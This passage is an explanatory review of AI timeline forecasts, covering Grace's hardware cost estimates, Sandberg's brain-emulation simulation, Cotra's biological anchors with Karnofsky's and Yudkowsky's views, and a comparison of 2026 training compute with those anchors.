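In 2015, Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, compared several estimates by asking what it would cost to rent the hardware for an hour, and when this would fall to $100, the hourly cost of a well-paid person. She assumed that prices fall tenfold every four years, so h is 1.2. The last column shows the result with h = 2.5.

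| Estimate | FLOP/s | Cost per hour in 2015 | $100 per hour, Grace | $100 per hour, h = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, converted to FLOP/s | 3 × 10¹³ | $3 | 2009 | 2002 |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | 2019 | 2023 |
| Roadmap, level 4 | 10¹⁸ | $100,000 | 2027 | 2040 |
| Roadmap, level 5 | 10²² | $1 billion | 2043 | 2073 |
| Roadmap, level 6 | 10²⁵ | $1 trillion | 2055 | 2098 |

She points out that passing such a date without human-level AI is also evidence. If people have had human-level hardware for years and still don't have the AI, then hardware can't be overwhelmingly more important than software. But nobody knows which row of the table is right.

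### Sandberg's simulation of brain emulation

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, dates all the steps of an emulation instead of computing alone. A Monte Carlo model draws random values for the uncertain quantities many times and counts the results. For each of 100,000 scenarios, the program:

1. picks a level of detail, usually close to level 5, and so an amount of computation
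2. picks a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion
3. picks a future price curve by fitting an S-shaped curve to a random sample of past data, so that progress eventually levels off
4. picks a year within the next 30 when serious work on scanning begins, and adds about ten years for the scanner to succeed
5. adds a much more uncertain delay for the neuroscience
6. takes the latest of the dates for computing, scanning and neuroscience

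The median date was 2064, with a quarter of the dates before 2053 and a quarter after 2080. Computing arrived last in 56% of the scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. When neuroscience comes last, computers keep getting cheaper in the meantime, so the first project might be able to run many copies at once.

These dates cover only the scenarios in which emulation arrives. In 20% of all scenarios, computers never became good enough, so the overall chance of emulation by 2064 was 40%. Fitting the curve to a different set of historical prices gave an earlier median of 2059, but emulation never arrived in 51% of scenarios. Its overall chance was therefore about 25% by 2059 and never reached 50%. With a simple exponential curve instead of an S-shaped one, the median was 2115.

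Sandberg says readers should be very skeptical of the predictions, since the inputs are largely his own guesses. The neuroscience was the hardest part for him to estimate, because researchers would learn which past projects it resembled only after they had solved much of it. He assumed that the problem has a solution. The model also puts no limit on the cost of scanning, although Schons estimates that the first human wiring map alone would cost about $100 billion. The model is most useful for showing how much the date depends on the guesses, since changing only the price curve moved the median by half a century.

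### Cotra's date and Karnofsky's defence of it

In 2020, Cotra got a median of about 2050 by applying the longer version of the formula to her biological anchors, with estimates of how quickly prices would fall, budgets would grow and algorithms would improve. She thought medians from 2040 to 2090 were defensible.

Karnofsky, who then co-led the foundation where Cotra worked, agrees with most criticisms of the method. He doesn't expect anyone to build transformative AI by training one enormous model through trial and error. He also accepts that computing may not be the main obstacle, since developers have to find a way to give a model huge numbers of attempts at tasks such as scientific research. A climate model includes every major factor known to affect temperature, whereas Cotra's calculation leaves out factors that will almost certainly matter. Karnofsky therefore doesn't use it to pinpoint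 a year, only to set limits on which probabilities are reasonable:

| Transformative AI by | His probability | Probabilities he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | Two in three | One in three to 90% |

Cotra projects that by 2060 developers will be able to afford almost any training run anyone thinks might be necessary, including runs for models ten times the size of a brain. They will also have had 40 years, and strong incentives, to solve other problems. By 2100 they could afford as much computation as evolution used. Holden Karnofsky would be mildly surprised if transformative AI hadn't arrived by 2060. That would normally mean a probability of 60–65%, but he lowers it to 50% because he thinks such a dramatic claim carries a burden of proof.

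Cotra gives a similar explanation in passages that Karnofsky quotes in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. She says that by the time people can afford one method, somebody may well have used it or a cheaper one. She expected her model to be too optimistic about years as close as 2025, when data and testing would hold developers back, and too pessimistic about years as far off as 2075, when people would probably have found a completely different method.

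An upper bound can support the lower ends of Karnofsky's ranges, but not the upper ends. If enough computation for a promising method will be affordable by 2060, it is hard to justify giving AI almost no chance by then. But to argue that the chance by 2036 is below 50%, he needs evidence that cheaper methods won't work by then, which is a claim about the least AI could cost. He says that long tasks might need too much computation and that 15 years might be too short to collect the right data. Both are possible, but neither follows from Cotra's estimates. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he concedes that the anchors give someone who expects AI soon on other grounds no reason to change their mind.

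### Yudkowsky's three factors

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* breaks the timing of AGI into three factors:

- how much computing power is available each year
- how much people know about intelligence and algorithms each year
- how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge

AGI becomes possible in the first year when enough computing is available for people to build it with what they know that year. Yudkowsky says that of these factors, only available computing follows a steady trend. Knowledge is hard to measure, and people know almost nothing about how much hardware each level of it would require. Ignorance of any one factor is enough to make the predicted date unreliable.

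He illustrates this with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth drops by one point every 18 months. Even someone who knew this was exactly true couldn't work out when the Earth would be in danger without knowing today's minimum. Similarly, a perfect graph of computer prices doesn't give a date for AGI.

He also finds it suspicious that Cotra's median was 30 years away, because the writer Charles Platt once observed that forecasts always put AI 30 years in the future. Karnofsky replies that past forecasts don't fit this rule very well and that his own median was 40 years away. Sarma and colleagues mention a similar pattern of 15 to 25 years, but say the evidence comes from a limited dataset. Moravec is a clear exception, because his date has stayed near 2030 since 1988.

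Yudkowsky's objection is good against anyone who predicts a date from hardware trends alone. It is less damaging to Karnofsky, who needs only some progress in knowledge over 40 years. Karnofsky does have to assume that money and time can usually produce the kind of knowledge that is missing, and the history of fusion shows that this isn't guaranteed.

### What went wrong with Cotra's forecast

Astral Codex Ten found in 2026 that Cotra's forecast went wrong because it underestimated how fast knowledge of algorithms would improve. She predicted spending on AI and the price of computation fairly well, but she expected better algorithms to make each FLOP only about 30% more useful each year. The real improvement was about 200% a year, or a factor of three.

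Cotra's main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 network, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise something nobody has built. Later research showed that algorithms improve at very different speeds on different tasks. By 2020 matching AlexNet was easy, and researchers had already found most of the simple improvements. They had far more room to improve on the harder tasks the newest models were attempting.

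The longer formula shows how much this mattered. Suppose AI needs 10³⁵ FLOP with the methods of 2020, a trillion times what GPT-3 used, and that growth stays constant:

| Assumption | Yearly growth in useful computation | Years from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates | 3.6× | 21.6 | 2042 |
| Only the algorithms corrected | 8.3× | 13.1 | 2033 |
| Everything corrected | 10.7× | 11.7 | 2032 |

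Cotra's own median was later than 2042 because she expected growth to slow. When the blogger John Crox put the newer growth rates into the researcher Tom Davidson's more elaborate version of her model, its date moved from 2043 to 2030.

Some critics had noticed the weak point. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra had spent the least time on algorithmic progress and relied on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, said the model was overconfident because it used single values for important growth rates instead of ranges. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

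The result supports Yudkowsky's view that algorithmic progress mattered most, but not his view that nobody can measure it. Researchers now plot that progress, and no completely new method has replaced the one Cotra studied. They still have no graph of how much computation AGI will ultimately take. The review also compares Cotra's date with current forecasts, since nobody can yet compare it with the arrival of AGI. If progress stalls, 2050 could be a better guess than 2030.

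### How today's models compare with the anchors

There seem to be no public estimates of the training computation for the leading closed models of 2026. Sarma and colleagues report that the computation used for frontier models has grown four- to sixfold per year since 2010. Extending that growth from GPT-3 in 2020 gives 4 × 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for 2026.

| Model or anchor | FLOP |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 10²³ |
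| One human lifetime at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 10²⁴ |
| Google's PaLM (2022) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| xAI's Grok 4 (2025), an outside estimate | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Largest models of 2026, extrapolated | 4 × 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁷ |
| Cotra's lifetime anchor | 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10³² |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ |

Cotra's figures are for 2020 methods, and algorithms have improved since. If the improvement is a factor of three per year, six years of progress make each FLOP 729 times as useful, so the largest training runs of 2026 are equivalent to about 3 × 10²⁹ to 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP with 2020 methods. This adjustment is rough, because researchers measure algorithmic progress on tasks that models can already do.

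A ceiling breaks if somebody carries out the procedure behind it, uses the full amount and fails. By that standard:

- **The lifetime anchor is probably broken.** Developers have gone past it, even in Cotra's adjusted version, and most people don't think the resulting models have changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This doesn't show that a brain's own way of learning would need more, since nobody has programmed a computer to learn as a child does.
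- **The short-horizon network is untested.** It is 30 to 300 times beyond the largest runs of 2026. If useful computation keeps growing tenfold each year, developers will get there in two or three years.
- **The evolution anchor is also untested.** It is still 2 × 10¹³ times more than the largest run of 2026. With a fixed budget, h = 2.5 and no help from better algorithms, affording it would take about 110 years.
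- **Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates are untested too,** because they assume software that nobody has. Hardware that meets them has shown only that hardware isn't enough.

Nobody will know how loose the higher bounds are until somebody builds AGI. If developers build it with the equivalent of 10³¹ FLOP in 2020 terms, the evolution anchor will have been too high by a factor of ten billion, though still correct as an upper bound.

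People may not agree on when AI has reached human level. Sarma and colleagues describe a test that scores AI systems against the abilities of a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%, with particular weaknesses in long-term memory. Someone who cares mainly about economic output might rate the same models quite differently. Researchers in the same organisation also reach very different conclusions from the same data. The median date on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, compared with 2047 in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026) reports that, by November 2026, the AI Futures Project expected AI systems to begin rapidly improving their own designs in 2027.

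### Brain emulation and purpose-built AI since 2014

When Sandberg made his model, it was reasonable to wonder whether emulation might come before purpose-built AI. Since then, purpose-built AI has advanced much faster than emulation. Sarma and colleagues cite a test of knowledge in many academic subjects on which the best score rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024. The research organisation METR measures how long tasks take skilled people and finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and by 2026 Astral Codex Ten described it as approaching a day.

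Over the same period, emulation researchers went from mapping the wiring of a worm to mapping that of a fly's whole nervous system, but they have not yet mapped a mouse brain or emulated any whole animal.

Funding explains some of the difference. Large technology companies were spending more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure by 2025, while Zanichelli and colleagues count fewer than 500 people worldwide working specifically on brain emulation. With similar funding, emulation might move much faster, so its slow progress is weak evidence about how hard it is, though good evidence about when it will arrive. Unless funding changes, emulation is very unlikely to produce AGI in the 2030s, when many forecasters expect purpose-built systems to do so.

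The emulation date would matter most if purpose-built AI stalled. Sarma and colleagues discuss some researchers who think deep learning has basic limitations that could delay AGI until the 2050s or later, close to Sandberg's median of 2064. Emulation could then be a second route to AGI at about the same time, but only if someone had funded decades of scanning and neuroscience while emulation still looked like the slower route.
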